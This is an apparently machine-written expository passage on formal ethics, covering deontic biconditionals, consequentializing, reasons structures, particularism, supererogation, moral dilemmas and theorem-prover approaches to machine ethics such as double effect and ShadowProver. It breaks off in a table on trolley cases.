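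This is a theory of how people think, so it could be true even if Scanlon's account of right and wrong is false. The two theories also treat bargaining power differently. In the Nash bargaining solution, each party's gain is what the agreement provides minus what that party would have without one, so people with good fallbacks do better. Suppose that if the patients fail to agree, a private doctor will treat A, who will be at 3.5, while B and C end up at 0. A's gain is 8.5 under option 1 and only 0.5 under option 2. The products of the gains are 8.5 × 1 × 1 = 8.5 and 0.5 × 4 × 4 = 8, so the solution changes to option 1, which gives A most of the medicine because A needs it less. Levine and colleagues recognise that many people think those with little or no bargaining power still have basic rights. Scanlon's theory can accommodate this more easily, since a person's burden grounds an objection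 whether or not that person has anything to bargain with.

If people do reason from imagined agreements, they must represent them somehow. A 2026 proposal is that the mind stores them as probabilistic programs, which calculate with degrees of uncertainty. The proposal compares these with "smart contracts", which are agreements written as ordinary computer code that executes automatically. Smart contracts are precise but brittle, and unforeseen cases have cost their users millions of dollars. Human agreements often leave terms vague on purpose, as when a constitution prohibits "unreasonable" searches without defining the word.

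A probabilistic program could contain a clause such as "you may act without asking if you are confident that this is what the other person wants". To apply it, the program would estimate the probability that the other person would consent, based on information about that person's beliefs and desires. The proposal is still a research programme without experimental results. It would let the condition of a biconditional depend on degrees of evidence, but "confident" would still need a threshold. For example, a nurse who is 80 per cent sure that a sleeping patient would want the medicine may give it if the threshold is 75 per cent, but not if it is 90.

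## Whether biconditionals can capture a whole theory

Utilitarianism and contractualism both fit the schema of deontic biconditionals once their terms have fixed meanings. Critics of the format object that biconditionals give verdicts without reasons, that there may be no finite condition that fits every case, that three statuses may be too few, and that some theories fit the schema only because their conditions contain an undefined term.

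### Same verdicts, different reasons

Suppose two people agree that an act is permissible if and only if no alternative would produce more happiness. One is a utilitarian, who thinks such acts are right because their outcomes are the best. The other thinks they are right because God wills them, and that a perfectly good God wants everyone to produce as much happiness as possible. The English clergyman William Paley held a view of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* uses the pair to show that one set of verdicts can have two different explanations. If both people stopped believing in God, only the second would lose the reason for maximising happiness.

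Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, compare this with a problem in the philosophy of science, where two theories can predict the same observations but explain them differently. Some philosophers hold that a scientific theory only has to fit the observations, so it matters little which of the two we choose. Others hold that at most one of the explanations is true. In ethics, James Dreier takes the first view. He holds that moral theories that necessarily give the same verdicts differ only in notation, like 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit. The temperature comparison doesn't fit Paley's case very well, because nobody who understands both scales could accept the Celsius reading and doubt the Fahrenheit one, but many people accept the utilitarian explanation and doubt the religious one.

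The format can record part of the difference. The utilitarian's condition refers to outcomes and the believer's refers to God's will, so their biconditionals differ even though the two conditions pick out the same acts. But as the debate about Scanlon's formula showed, a biconditional doesn't specify what explains what, so an author who thinks the condition explains the verdict has to add that claim separately.

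### Restating a rival theory as "maximise the good"

Consequentialism is the family of theories on which an act is right if and only if no alternative has a better outcome. Utilitarians measure outcomes by happiness, but other consequentialists also count knowledge, fairness or respect for rights. This flexibility lets philosophers "consequentialise" a rival theory by finding a ranking of outcomes on which maximising the good yields the same verdicts as the rival.

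The usual method is to count whatever matters morally in the rival theory as part of the outcome. In the earlier promise case, the robot could achieve a total of 13 instead of 12 by breaking its promises to patients B and C (option 1). If each broken promise makes the outcome worse by 2 points, option 1 is worth only 9, so the robot must keep its promises.

This still doesn't match what most people think about promises. Suppose Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises, but only by breaking one of his own. Most people think he should keep it. Yet two broken promises are worse than one, other things being equal, so if the ranking is the same for everyone, Abe should break his. Consequentialisers therefore usually let the ranking vary from person to person, so that Abe ranks breaking one promise himself as worse than other people breaking two. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*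 gives an extreme example, in which an absolute ban on lying becomes the requirement that each agent assign infinite disvalue to her own lies.

A general recipe for restating a rival theory in consequentialist terms is to rank the outcome of every act the theory permits above the outcomes of the alternatives it forbids. If this always worked, "maximise the good" would rule nothing out, and consequentialism would be empty.

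Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that it doesn't always work. He takes consequentialism to mean that there is one thing, the good, that everyone ought to maximise. In his exact definition, a theory is consequentialist if and only if there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds such that, in every situation, the permissible options are those that rank highest. He proves that a theory satisfies this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

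- **Agent neutrality.** If two people face the same options, the same ones are permissible for both.
- **No moral dilemmas.** In every situation, at least one option is permissible.
- **Dominance.** If one option is permissible and another is forbidden when both are available, the second is forbidden in every situation where the first is available.

The verdict about Abe violates agent neutrality. Brown considers ranking pairs of a world and a person, so that Abe and Bert can each maximise the good from their own position. He finds that this doesn't help, because no one ever has to choose between a world paired with Abe and a world paired with Bert. We can reorder such pairs without changing any verdict, so many rankings are suitable, not exactly one. A consequentialiser may reply that requiring exactly one ranking is too strict, since each agent needs only his or her own. That reply is reasonable,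 but accepting it means giving up the idea of a single good that everyone ought to promote.

Brown uses a "satisficing" version of utilitarianism to show how a theory can violate dominance. In this version, an option is permissible if and only if it produces at least 80 per cent as much well-being as every alternative.

| | Well-being | Situation 1 | Situation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 100 | Permissible | Permissible |
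| World 2 | 80 | Forbidden | Permissible |
| World 3 | 120 | Permissible | Not available |
| World 4 | 60 | Not available | Forbidden |

The verdicts in situation 1 require world 1 to rank above world 2, but the verdicts in situation 2 require the two to tie, so no single ranking can fit both. The satisficing theory is still a clear biconditional. Brown's result therefore limits what we can express as "maximise the good", but not what we can express as biconditionals.

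One could try to rescue the ranking by describing the options more fully, so that "world 2 when world 3 is available" and "world 2 when world 3 isn't available" become different options. Dietrich and List show that this always works if each option's description includes the whole situation. But each option can then occur in only one situation, so the ranking just restates the original verdicts.

### Which properties matter and how they weigh

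Dietrich and List's own solution is to make the reasons part of the theory. A *reasons structure* has two components:

- a function *N* that gives, for each context *K*, the set *N*(*K*) of properties that matter in that context;
- a weighing relation ⊵ between sets of properties, where *S* ⊵ *S*′ means that *S* outweighs *S*′ or ties with it.

Let *N*(*x*, *K*) be the set of relevant properties that option *x* has in context *K*. Then *x* is permissible in *K* if and only if *N*(*x*, *K*) ⊵ *N*(*y*, *K*) for every available option *y*. A theory completes this deontic biconditional by specifying *N*, which determines the properties that matter, and ⊵, which determines how they weigh against each other. For utilitarians, the relevant properties have the form "the total welfare is *w*", and a higher total outweighs a lower one.

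Egoism shows how two reasons structures can lead to the same verdicts. Suppose Ann and Bob each have to choose between two distributions. The first gives Ann 5 and Bob 1, and the second gives Ann 2 and Bob 4.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What matters when Ann chooses | Ann's welfare | The chooser's welfare |
| What matters when Bob chooses | Bob's welfare | The chooser's welfare |
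| Ann must choose | The first distribution | The first distribution |
| Bob must choose | The second distribution | The second distribution |

In version 1, different things matter for different people, but we can tell how much welfare Ann gets from the distribution alone. In version 2, the same thing matters for everyone, but we need to know who is choosing to tell how much welfare the chooser gets. The first distribution, for example, gives the chooser 5 if Ann chooses and 1 if Bob does. Dietrich and List classify version 1 as relativist and consequentialist, and version 2 as universalist and non-consequentialist. Probably few egoists would care which version they held, and some differences between reasons structures seem to be little more than differences in how a theory is written down. This pair therefore supports Dreier better than Paley's case does.

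The framework is more useful for judgements that seem to go round in a circle. Dietrich and List take an example from Alex Voorhoeve, inspired by the work of Larry Temkin, and give each option a total welfare:

- curing one young person of a terminal illness (5,000);
- saving 10,000 people from a considerable impairment (10,000);
- saving several billion people from a very slight impairment (15,000).

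Many people would help the 10,000 over the one, and the billions over the 10,000, but would help the one over the billions. No ranking of the three options from best to worst fits these judgements. Dietrich and List add a second relevant property, "disrespectful". An option is disrespectful if someone would lose very much more from it than anyone would lose from some available alternative. In their example, helping the billions is disrespectful only when it is possible to cure the terminal illness instead. Any option that isn't disrespectful outweighs any that is, and otherwise more welfare outweighs less. All three judgements follow, and if all three options are available, the theory selects helping the 10,000. But these results depend heavily on the definition of "disrespectful". The example stipulates that letting someone die to spare others a considerable impairment isn't disrespectful,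 and a critic could ask why.

A reasons structure can also be as uninformative as a contrived ranking. If we count "being option *x* in context *K*" as a relevant property, we can represent any set of verdicts without explaining any of them. Dietrich and List conclude that we must first decide which properties could matter morally. This is partly a moral decision, and the formalism can't settle it.

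### Can a finite condition fit every case?

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, thinks that the same feature can matter in different ways in different cases. That an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it. But if the law interferes with an area of private life that it should leave alone, its illegality may be a reason to do it, as a protest. Dancy calls this the holism of reasons. The particularist argument against ethical theories runs roughly as follows:

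1. Whether a feature counts for or against an act depends on the other features of the case.
2. There is no limit to the other features that can make a difference.
3. So no finite condition gives the right verdict in every case.

Dietrich and List formally define a theory as atomistic if adding the same further properties to both sides of a comparison never changes the result, and as holistic otherwise. For example, a theory is holistic if obeying an ordinary law outweighs breaking it, but breaking it outweighs obeying it when both options also have the property that the law intrudes on private life. Giving each property a fixed weight and adding up the weights can't produce this reversal, because the extra property adds the same amount to both sides.

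Step 1 alone doesn't establish the conclusion. We can divide "breaks the law" into "breaks an intrusive law", which counts in favour of an act, and "breaks any other law", which counts against it. Each of these has a fixed weight, and the condition is still finite. Dietrich and List show that such a redescription is always possible if we may choose the properties freely, though the results can be very artificial. The properties in this example seem natural enough.

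Generalists, who believe that there are true moral principles, can also use rules with exceptions. The American philosopher John Horty does this with default logic, in which a rule supports a conclusion unless something defeats it. A small set of rules for Dancy's example might be:

- If an act breaks the law, don't do it.
- If the law is intrusive, set the first rule aside, and treat breaking the law as a justified protest.
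- If the protest would endanger bystanders, set the second rule aside.

For an ordinary parking regulation, only the first rule applies. For a law against private religious worship, the second rule defeats the first. If the worshippers plan to light fires in a crowded building, the third rule defeats the second and the first applies again. The relevance of illegality varies from case to case, as Dancy says, but three rules are enough to determine it, so holism is compatible with a finite theory.

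A particularist can fall back on step 2 and say that the list of exceptions never ends. The generalist shouldn't answer by adding "unless something else defeats this rule", since this would protect the rule from every counterexample. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith give a better answer. People learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases, which they argue would be impossible if right acts had no pattern in common. This is a strong argument that there is a pattern, but a weaker one that anyone can write it down. People can reliably recognise a friend's face, for example, without being able to give a condition that fits all and only pictures of that friend.

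The argument for particularism is inconclusive, but it makes any finished list of rules look suspect. A particularist could still accept that such a list gives the right verdicts in most ordinary cases.

### Are three statuses enough?

In *Saints and Heroes* (1958), J. O. Urmson complained that moral philosophers had left no room for some of the most admirable acts. He imagined a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save his comrades. The act isn't wrong, and it isn't a duty, since nobody could have demanded it of him, but it would be absurd to call it morally indifferent. Philosophers call acts that go beyond duty supererogatory.

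In the terminology of deontic biconditionals, the soldier's act and the choice between two identical tins of soup are both neutral. But only the choice of soup is morally indifferent, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes "optional" from "indifferent".

We can keep the three statuses and subdivide the neutral acts. Dietrich and List suggest supplementing the set of permissible options with a second set, which contains the permissible options that a saint or hero would choose. An option is supererogatory if and only if it belongs to the second set and some other permissible option doesn't. In Urmson's case, the soldier may take cover or fall on the grenade, and a hero would fall on it. The biconditional correctly classifies falling on the grenade as supererogatory, but only because we already know what a hero would do.

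Schefflerian utilitarianism suggests a more informative condition. It compares acts by the utility they produce for people other than the agent, and by the total utility for everyone, with the agent's own counted ten times. An act is permissible if and only if no alternative does better on both measures. In the earlier example of the borrowed electric car, suppose returning it fully charged would bring your friend 3 units of pleasure and reduce yours by 1.

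| | Utility for others | Your utility × 10 | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the car fully | 3 | −10 | −7 |
| Return it with the charge you owe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Charging the car fully does better on the first measure and worse on the second, so both acts are neutral. Act utilitarianism would make charging it fully obligatory, because 3 is more than 1. We can call a neutral act supererogatory if it does more for others than some other permissible act, without mentioning saints or heroes. If your friend would gain 12 units, the weighted total for charging the car fully rises to 2, and doing so becomes obligatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that the number ten seems arbitrary.

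Selmer Bringsjord has proposed a longer "ethical hierarchy" for robots and people. It divides supererogatory acts into civil and heroic ones, and adds uncivil and devilish acts at the other end of the scale. Bringsjord argues that most deontic logics can't express these distinctions. This is a fair criticism of the logics, but it doesn't count against biconditionals, because a theory can give each of the seven statuses its own condition, and we can test seven conditions for completeness and consistency just as we would test three.

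### When every option is forbidden

Suppose the care robot has promised its only dose of medicine to each of two patients, B and C. Its rules absolutely forbid breaking a promise. Whatever it does, it will break at least one, so every option is forbidden. In Dietrich and List's terms, the set of permissible options is empty.

At first sight the rules pass both tests, because each option has exactly one status. As with the two patients who rang at the same time, the trouble starts when we connect the duties, but this argument doesn't rely on the no-conflicts principle:

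1. The robot ought to give the dose to B.
2. The robot ought to give the dose to C.
3. If an agent ought to do each of two things, the agent ought to do both. So the robot ought to give the dose to B and give it to C.
4. The robot can't do both.
5. If an agent ought to do something, the agent can do it. So it is false that the robot ought to do both.

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. Someone who thinks the robot really has both duties must deny either that duties combine in this way or that "ought" implies "can".

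Standard deontic logic rules out such conflicts, and some philosophers would call this a defect even if there are no moral dilemmas. They think logic should stay neutral between serious moral theories, some of which allow dilemmas. Nair rejects this demand for neutrality, in keeping with his view that logic and ethics can each give us reason to revise the other.

Dilemmas can also arise from the exact wording of a theory. Recall the choice between restoring one patient's sight and relieving another's chronic pain, which some philosophers think we can't compare. Consider two conditions for "permissible":

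- no alternative is better;
- the option is at least as good as every alternative.

These are equivalent if we can compare any two options. If we can't, the first condition permits both treatments and the second forbids both.

Brown defends the first condition with an analogy. A guide promises to show a visitor one of the most impressive sights in Britain and takes them to Salisbury Cathedral. Suppose no sight is more impressive, but the cathedral isn't "at least as impressive" as Stonehenge because the two are too different to compare. The visitor has no grounds for complaint. In the same way, Brown argues, an option is one of the best if no other option is better, and a consequentialist can't call it wrong. Dreier accepts that consequentialism can't produce dilemmas in which every option is forbidden, but he thinks theories with such dilemmas are implausible anyway.

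The robot's rule, "an act is forbidden if and only if it breaks a promise", is still an intelligible biconditional. Anyone who adopts it has to either use a weaker logic than standard logic or revise the rule after discovering that it leaves the robot with nothing it may do.

### Overall verdicts and single reasons

All the statuses so far, including supererogatory and heroic, classify an act as a whole. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) argue that people who build artificial agents need more kinds of moral category than this. They distinguish between deontic categories such as "right" and "forbidden", evaluative categories such as "good" and "better", categories of fittingness such as "appropriate" and "justified", and reasons for and against an act. They also distinguish overall categories, which give the final assessment of an act, from contributory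 ones, which are only inputs to that assessment.

Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for dinner, and on the way you see a child drowning. Overall, you ought to save the child. But your promise is still a reason to go to dinner, and it explains why you should apologise to your friend afterwards. A set of biconditionals that makes saving the child obligatory and going to dinner forbidden doesn't include this reason or what it explains.

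Knoks and Slavkovik apply these distinctions to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward. A *policy* specifies what the program does in each state of its environment, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected total reward. If the rewards represent morality, it is natural to accept another deontic biconditional, namely that an action is right in a given state if and only if an optimal policy includes it.

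The reward can't be a deontic status, because rewards come in degrees and rightness doesn't. It could measure how good an action is, or how strong the reason for it is. But the program receives only one number for each action, while real actions are usually good in some respects and bad in others, as smoking a cigarette is pleasant but unhealthy. A reward of 2 might represent a pleasure of 5 minus a harm of 3, or a benefit of 2 with no harm.

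This may not matter for the verdicts, because Dietrich and List show that any theory with several relevant properties has a counterpart that gives the same verdicts but combines each option's relevant properties into one. If these combined properties fit on a numerical scale, one reward may be enough to make a program act rightly. But it isn't enough to explain why the action is right, so Knoks and Slavkovik favour systems that can explain their overall verdicts by citing particular reasons.

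They also show how an optimal policy can include a terrible act. In "Cake or Death", a toy problem by David Abel and colleagues, a program isn't told whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. Baking the cake earns a reward of 1 in one possible state, and killing the people earns 3 in the other. The best policy is to ask which state it is in and then act accordingly, which Abel and colleagues regard as sensible. But in the second state, this policy includes killing three people, so on the biconditional above the killing is right. The program has followed the rule correctly, and the fault is in the rewards.

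### Ross's balance of duties

Ross's *prima facie* duties are contributory in the sense just described. We can still write his theory as a biconditional about overall rightness by saying that an act is right if and only if no alternative has a better balance of *prima facie* duties. If we can compare any two balances, the theory is complete and consistent.

But the word "balance" doesn't specify how to weigh the duties, which is the difficult part. In the promise case, one follower of Ross may think that two promises outweigh one point of benefit, and another may think the opposite. Both accept the biconditional, but they can disagree about which option the balance favours.

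As with contractualism, we can test the theory against cases only if we fix the weights in advance. Suppose that each point of benefit counts for 1 and each broken promise counts for −2. Option 1 then scores 13 − 4 = 9 against 12 for option 2, so the robot must keep its promises. It also follows that the robot must break them if option 1 offers a benefit of more than 16 points, and a critic can ask whether that is true. (Some programs learn such weights from experts' verdicts on particular cases.)

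The arithmetic is the same as when we consequentialised the duty to keep promises. But Ross thought that having made a promise is itself a reason to keep it, and denied that breaking it is wrong because it makes the outcome worse. He would also have rejected the fixed weights, since he left the ranking of duties to intuition. He was therefore a generalist about which features matter and close to a particularist about how much they matter.

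### What a virtuous person would do

In *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse also states her theory as a biconditional. She says that an act is right if and only if it is what a virtuous agent would characteristically do in the circumstances. The word "characteristically" allows for the occasional lapse, as when a generous person is too tired to be generous. Hursthouse defines a virtue as a character trait that human beings need to flourish, rather than as a disposition to do right acts. This avoids an obvious circle, but the theory then needs an account of flourishing that doesn't already assume that flourishing people act rightly.

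Even if we know exactly what virtue is, the biconditional has a problem with people who aren't virtuous. Robert Johnson gives the example of a habitual liar who is trying to reform, perhaps by writing down each lie. This seems right, but a virtuous person would have no lies to write down. The "only if" half is therefore false. One remedy is to ask what a virtuous person would advise the liar to do. But Professor Procrastinate's case showed that the best advice isn't always true.

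Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning*, try to avoid defining virtue in advance. They turn Zagzebski's idea of learning from admired exemplars into a procedure for a machine:

1. The learner admires another agent's action if it believes that the action has positive total utility and no bad consequences. A further condition allows some learners to feel admiration more readily than others.
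2. If the learner admires an agent at least *n* times, that agent becomes an exemplar.
3. The learner observes the exemplar and looks for traits, which are kinds of action that the exemplar performs in a large fraction of the situations where there are alternatives.
4. The learner finds a general description of the situations in which a trait appears, and links this description to the action.

In their example, an honest market seller says "broken" when an item is broken and "unbroken" when it is unbroken. The learner replaces the words that differ with a variable, and so acquires the trait of stating an item's condition, whatever it is. The generalisation needs only two observations, whereas most machine learning needs many examples.

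The procedure can easily generalise too far. Govindarajulu and colleagues describe a learner that sees someone being truthful to a few people and concludes that it should be truthful to everyone. Such a learner would tell a burglar where the neighbours keep their spare key. It would need to see exemplars stay silent, and it would need a way to represent exceptions, as default logic does.

The test for admiration is also too strict. A surgeon who saves a life by a painful operation would earn no admiration if the pain counted as a separate bad consequence. The test is also mainly a utility calculation, so it is unclear how much of the theory is virtue ethics. Govindarajulu and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who defines virtue as loving what is good or hating what is bad. They say that someone still has to show how Hurka's account differs from a formal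 version of consequentialism. They describe their own formalisation as embryonic and leave open where its utilities should come from.

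## From criteria to theorem provers

A robot that follows a deontic biconditional has to work out whether the biconditional's condition holds. Theorem provers can do part of this work. Given a biconditional and a description of the situation as premises, a prover may be able to derive an action's deontic status. A research group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute has pursued this idea since at least 2006 and produced the formalisation of virtue ethics described above.

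### Acting only on proof

In their 2006 proposal, Bringsjord and colleagues require that a robot take only permissible actions and that it perform every relevant obligatory action, subject to ties and conflicts. The designers supply three groups of formulas as premises: an ethical code, general truths (for example, that if moment A is later than B and B is later than C, then A is later than C), and local facts such as the floor plan of a hospital. The robot must have a proof that each meaningful action it takes is at least permissible. If the prover can't determine whether an action is permissible, the robot stops and consults its human overseers.

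They prefer proof to testing because software can pass every test and still fail on the next case, whereas a valid proof covers every case that satisfies its premises. This is an advantage, but it means we have to trust the premises instead of the robot's behaviour. The rule about stopping is also less cautious than it sounds, because standing still is one of the robot's alternatives. If a patient stops breathing while the robot waits for advice, waiting may be forbidden.

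Their example involves two robots that look after two patients in intensive care. The first robot could switch off its patient's life support without permission, to obtain organs for five other people. The second could delay its patient's expensive painkiller to save the hospital money. The best outcome is that neither does so. Bringsjord and colleagues ask whether that outcome is provable under each of four codes:

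| Code | What it requires | Is the best outcome provable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first robot switches off life support | No |
| 2 | The second robot doesn't delay the painkiller | No |
| 3 | Both robots do the harmful thing | No |
| 4 | Neither robot does the harmful thing | Yes |

Code 2 fails because it places no restriction on the first robot. The proof for code 4 needs the further assumption that the robots fulfil their most stringent duties, because deontic logic doesn't include the principle that whatever is obligatory happens.

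The result is unsurprising, since code 4 forbids exactly the two actions in question. To choose a code, one supposes each in turn, works out what would follow, and selects the one that leads to the best outcome. This method closely resembles rule utilitarianism, although Bringsjord and colleagues leave open how to rank the outcomes.

Standard deontic logic can't express the example properly because it doesn't represent agents. "It ought to be that the patient gets the painkiller" doesn't specify which robot should bring it. The 2006 proposal therefore uses a logic by John Horty that can express that a particular agent ought to see to it that something happens.

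Bringsjord and colleagues admit three difficulties. Their two conditions describe a world in which nobody breaks a duty, but human colleagues will break theirs, and Chisholm's puzzle shows how hard it is to reason about what to do after that. Reasoning in expressive logics is slow, though they expected a robot to need at most about four million formulas. And the method doesn't work where people can't formulate a code, so they recommend keeping robots out of life-or-death situations of that kind.

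### The Four Steps

Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, summarise the group's later approach in four steps:

1. Choose an ethical theory, or several.
2. Automate the search for proofs about which actions the theory allows.
3. Build this reasoning into the robot's operating system, so that all its other software has to comply.
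4. Install the system in a physical robot.

The alternative to step 3 is to add safeguards on top of the operating system that block only obviously dangerous actions. This is quicker to build, but they argue that it allows unethical behaviour that nobody foresaw.

The group's clearest remark about Feldman's biconditionals, in the 2021 paper, is that formally inclined ethicists have long taken biconditionals like the one about maximising happiness to capture "key parts" of utilitarian theories. This is weaker than the claim that a theory is just a set of biconditionals. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) likewise treats a theory as broader than the principles that fall under it, and refers readers to Feldman's textbook for the main theories.

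The condition can also refer to the agent's beliefs, so that an action is obligatory if and only if the agent *believes* that it maximises happiness. Suppose a mislabelled chart convinces the care robot that option 2 in the medicine case maximises happiness. Option 1 is still obligatory under the original biconditional, but option 2 is obligatory under the version about beliefs.

The prover looks for conclusions of the form O(χ, *a*, α), which means that in context χ, agent *a* is obligated to do α. The three places correspond to the context, agent and action in the schema for deontic biconditionals, and O(χ, *a*, ¬α) means that α is forbidden. In their part of Nallur, Dennis and colleagues' *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu explain this notation and define rights by a biconditional, under which one agent has a right not to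 be harmed by another if and only if the other is obligated not to harm it.

In their example, a robot is obligated to do something because a human commanded it. A program checks such a conclusion the same way it would check a step in elementary logic, by confirming that the inference matches a rule on an approved list.

However, "if a human commands it, it is obligatory" is only the "if" half of a biconditional, so a prover can't use it to show that fetching water is permissible when nobody has mentioned water. The designers can fix this by listing everything that makes an action forbidden, or by treating an action as permissible whenever the prover finds no proof that it is forbidden. The second option has the same drawback as the easy repair of the hospital rule, because any action the designers forgot becomes permissible.

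Relying on the absence of a proof is also difficult because no program can determine, for every statement of first-order logic (the ordinary logic of "all" and "some"), whether a proof of it exists. A prover that has found no proof after a minute might still find one if it runs longer.

### More than one theory at once

The 2006 proposal lets designers combine theories, for instance by using a utilitarian rule for doses of painkillers and absolute duties for mercy killing. But in their part of the paper by Nallur and colleagues, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu concede that the main theories are "pairwise inconsistent" and that they don't yet have a solution to recommend.

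In the medicine case, act utilitarianism makes option 1 obligatory, and the maximin version of contractualism makes option 2 obligatory. If a robot accepts both theories without restriction, its premises contradict each other. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so the robot could prove that it may leave the medicine in the cupboard.

Vivek Nallur proposes letting the people affected decide which principle applies. His example is a robot with a camera that lets relatives visit an elderly person remotely. When the person is in the bedroom, the carer's need for access conflicts with the person's privacy, and the robot follows the principle that those involved have said they prefer for such cases. This prevents the contradiction, but the robot still needs a rule for when those people disagree.

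Assigning each theory its own domain works only if no decision falls into two domains. Whether to give a dying patient a large dose of painkiller that will also shorten their life, for example, is a decision about doses and, arguably, about killing.

### The doctrine of double effect

Philosophers have traditionally handled such cases with the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas and concerns actions that have both good and bad effects. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, state it as a biconditional. An action complies with the doctrine if and only if:

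1. the action is not forbidden to begin with;
2. its net good is greater than some positive threshold γ;
3. the agent intends only the good effects and none of the bad ones;
4. the bad effects are not a means to the good ones;
5. if there are bad effects, the agent would rather not have to perform the action, which is unavoidable.

Suppose a doctor gives a dying patient enough morphine to relieve severe pain, knowing that it may shorten the patient's life by a day. Giving morphine isn't generally forbidden, and the relief outweighs the lost day. The doctor intends the relief, which comes from the drug and not from the patient's death. If the doctor instead gave a lethal injection to end the pain, death would be the means of ending it, so clause 4 would rule the injection out.

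Clause 1 contains the word "forbidden", so the doctrine would be circular if this meant the final verdict. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord avoid the circle by assuming that another theory has already ranked actions. If we write F₀ for "forbidden according to the prior theory" and N for net good, the first four clauses become:

*x* is permissible ↔ ¬F₀(*x*) ∧ N(*x*) > γ ∧ the agent intends a good effect of *x* and no bad one ∧ no bad effect of *x* is a means to a good one.

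Double effect is therefore a filter on another theory's verdicts, and its results depend heavily on that theory. If the theory is act utilitarianism, clause 1 excludes everything except the best actions, and the other clauses can only forbid more. If it is a list of prohibited kinds of action, the result depends on how we describe the action, and the doctrine doesn't determine which description to use. In their 2021 paper, Bringsjord and colleagues consider a military squad deciding whether to destroy a former hospital where terrorists may be planning an attack and civilians may be sheltering. They describe the action as blowing up a structure, which they say isn't generally forbidden in itself, so clause 1 holds. If the squad instead described it as bombing a building that may contain civilians, a code that protects civilians could forbid it at once.

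The clauses can't serve as a complete theory of right action either. Reading a newspaper is permissible, but it fails clause 2 because it does very little good. Govindarajulu and colleagues therefore apply the doctrine only to dilemmas in which every available action has both significantly good and significantly bad consequences.

### Why belief and intention need special operators

First-order logic lets us replace a name with any other name for the same thing. If Moe owns the knife and the owner of the knife is tall, then Moe is tall. But this rule fails for what people know, as an example from Govindarajulu and Bringsjord shows. All three of these statements can be true of a detective:

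1. The detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer.
2. The detective doesn't know that Moe is the killer.
3. Moe is the owner of the knife.

If we treat "knows" as an ordinary relation, we can use statement 3 to replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" in statement 1. It then follows that the detective knows that Moe is the killer, which contradicts statement 2. Intention raises the same problem. Oedipus intended to marry the queen of Thebes but didn't intend to marry his mother, though they were the same woman.

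A modal operator, such as "the detective knows that ...", is a symbol that applies to a whole sentence, and logicians can restrict which replacements are allowed inside that sentence. The group's logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus, has operators for knowledge, belief, desire, intention, perception, communication and obligation. Each operator has an agent and a time attached, so a formula can state that a robot believed something at noon and no longer believes it at one o'clock. The rest of the logic is the event calculus, which describes how events start and end conditions in the world. For example, switching a trolley to another track ends the condition that it is on the first track and starts the condition that it is on the second.

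The logic also has rules that relate these attitudes to each other. In Govindarajulu and colleagues' account of virtue ethics, for example, an agent intends to fulfil a duty if it believes that it is in a certain situation, believes that it has the duty in that situation, and does have it. This rule is false of people, who often know their duty and neglect it, but it is a sensible specification for a robot.

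Another rule makes agents believe everything that is provable from their beliefs. Govindarajulu and colleagues acknowledge that humans don't do this, and think the rule better fits more deliberate agents, such as organisations. The rules they list don't treat intention the same way, and double effect depends on this difference. If agents intended every consequence they could foresee, the doctor with the morphine would intend to shorten the patient's life, and clause 3 would forbid every action with a known bad effect.

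### How the prover works

There are excellent theorem provers for first-order logic but few for a logic with so many operators. One could treat the operators as ordinary relations, which is fast but leads to contradictions like the one about Moe. Or one could describe the whole system of proof inside first-order logic, which is accurate but can be extremely slow. The group's own program, ShadowProver, uses a third method called shadowing. Govindarajulu and colleagues set it out for a small logic with operators for belief, obligation and goals:

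1. Replace every formula that begins with a modal operator with a plain symbol that has no internal structure.
2. Ask a first-order prover whether the goal follows. If it does, stop.
3. If it doesn't, go back to the original formulas and apply the modal rules to them. Also reason inside each agent's beliefs, using the same procedure.
4. Add the results to the premises and start again. If there was nothing new to add, report failure.

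In the simplest example, the premises are that John believes he is happy and that John believes he is smiling, and the goal is that John believes he is happy and smiling. Step 1 replaces these three formulas with P, Q and R. A first-order prover can't derive R from P and Q. In step 3, the program derives "happy and smiling" from "happy" and "smiling" within John's beliefs and adds the result to the premises. On the second round, R is a premise, so the goal follows.

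The method also avoids the contradiction about Moe. "The detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer" becomes one symbol and "the detective knows that Moe is the killer" becomes another. Neither symbol contains a name that the first-order prover could replace.

Govindarajulu and colleagues leave the algorithm's soundness and completeness for future work. The algorithm is *sound* if everything it proves follows from the premises by the rules of the logic, and *complete* if it finds a proof whenever there is one. An unsound program might certify a forbidden action. The effect of incompleteness depends on how the robot uses the prover. If the robot needs a proof that an action is permissible, as in 2006, it stops and asks for help when the prover misses one. But a robot that acts unless the prover shows the action is forbidden will go ahead with a forbidden action if the prover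 misses the proof.

The small logic also can't express beliefs that agents have about themselves as themselves. A soldier might read that Private Jones will die in an explosion without realising that he is Private Jones, and the group needs this distinction for its account of self-sacrifice.

### Two runaway trolleys

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the doctrine on two familiar cases. In both, a trolley is about to kill two people. In the first, the agent can switch it to another track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the agent can push that person in front of the trolley, which will stop it but kill him. They gave each death a utility of −1 at every moment from the time it happens and set the threshold γ at 0.5.

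| | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas describing the situation | 39 | 38 |
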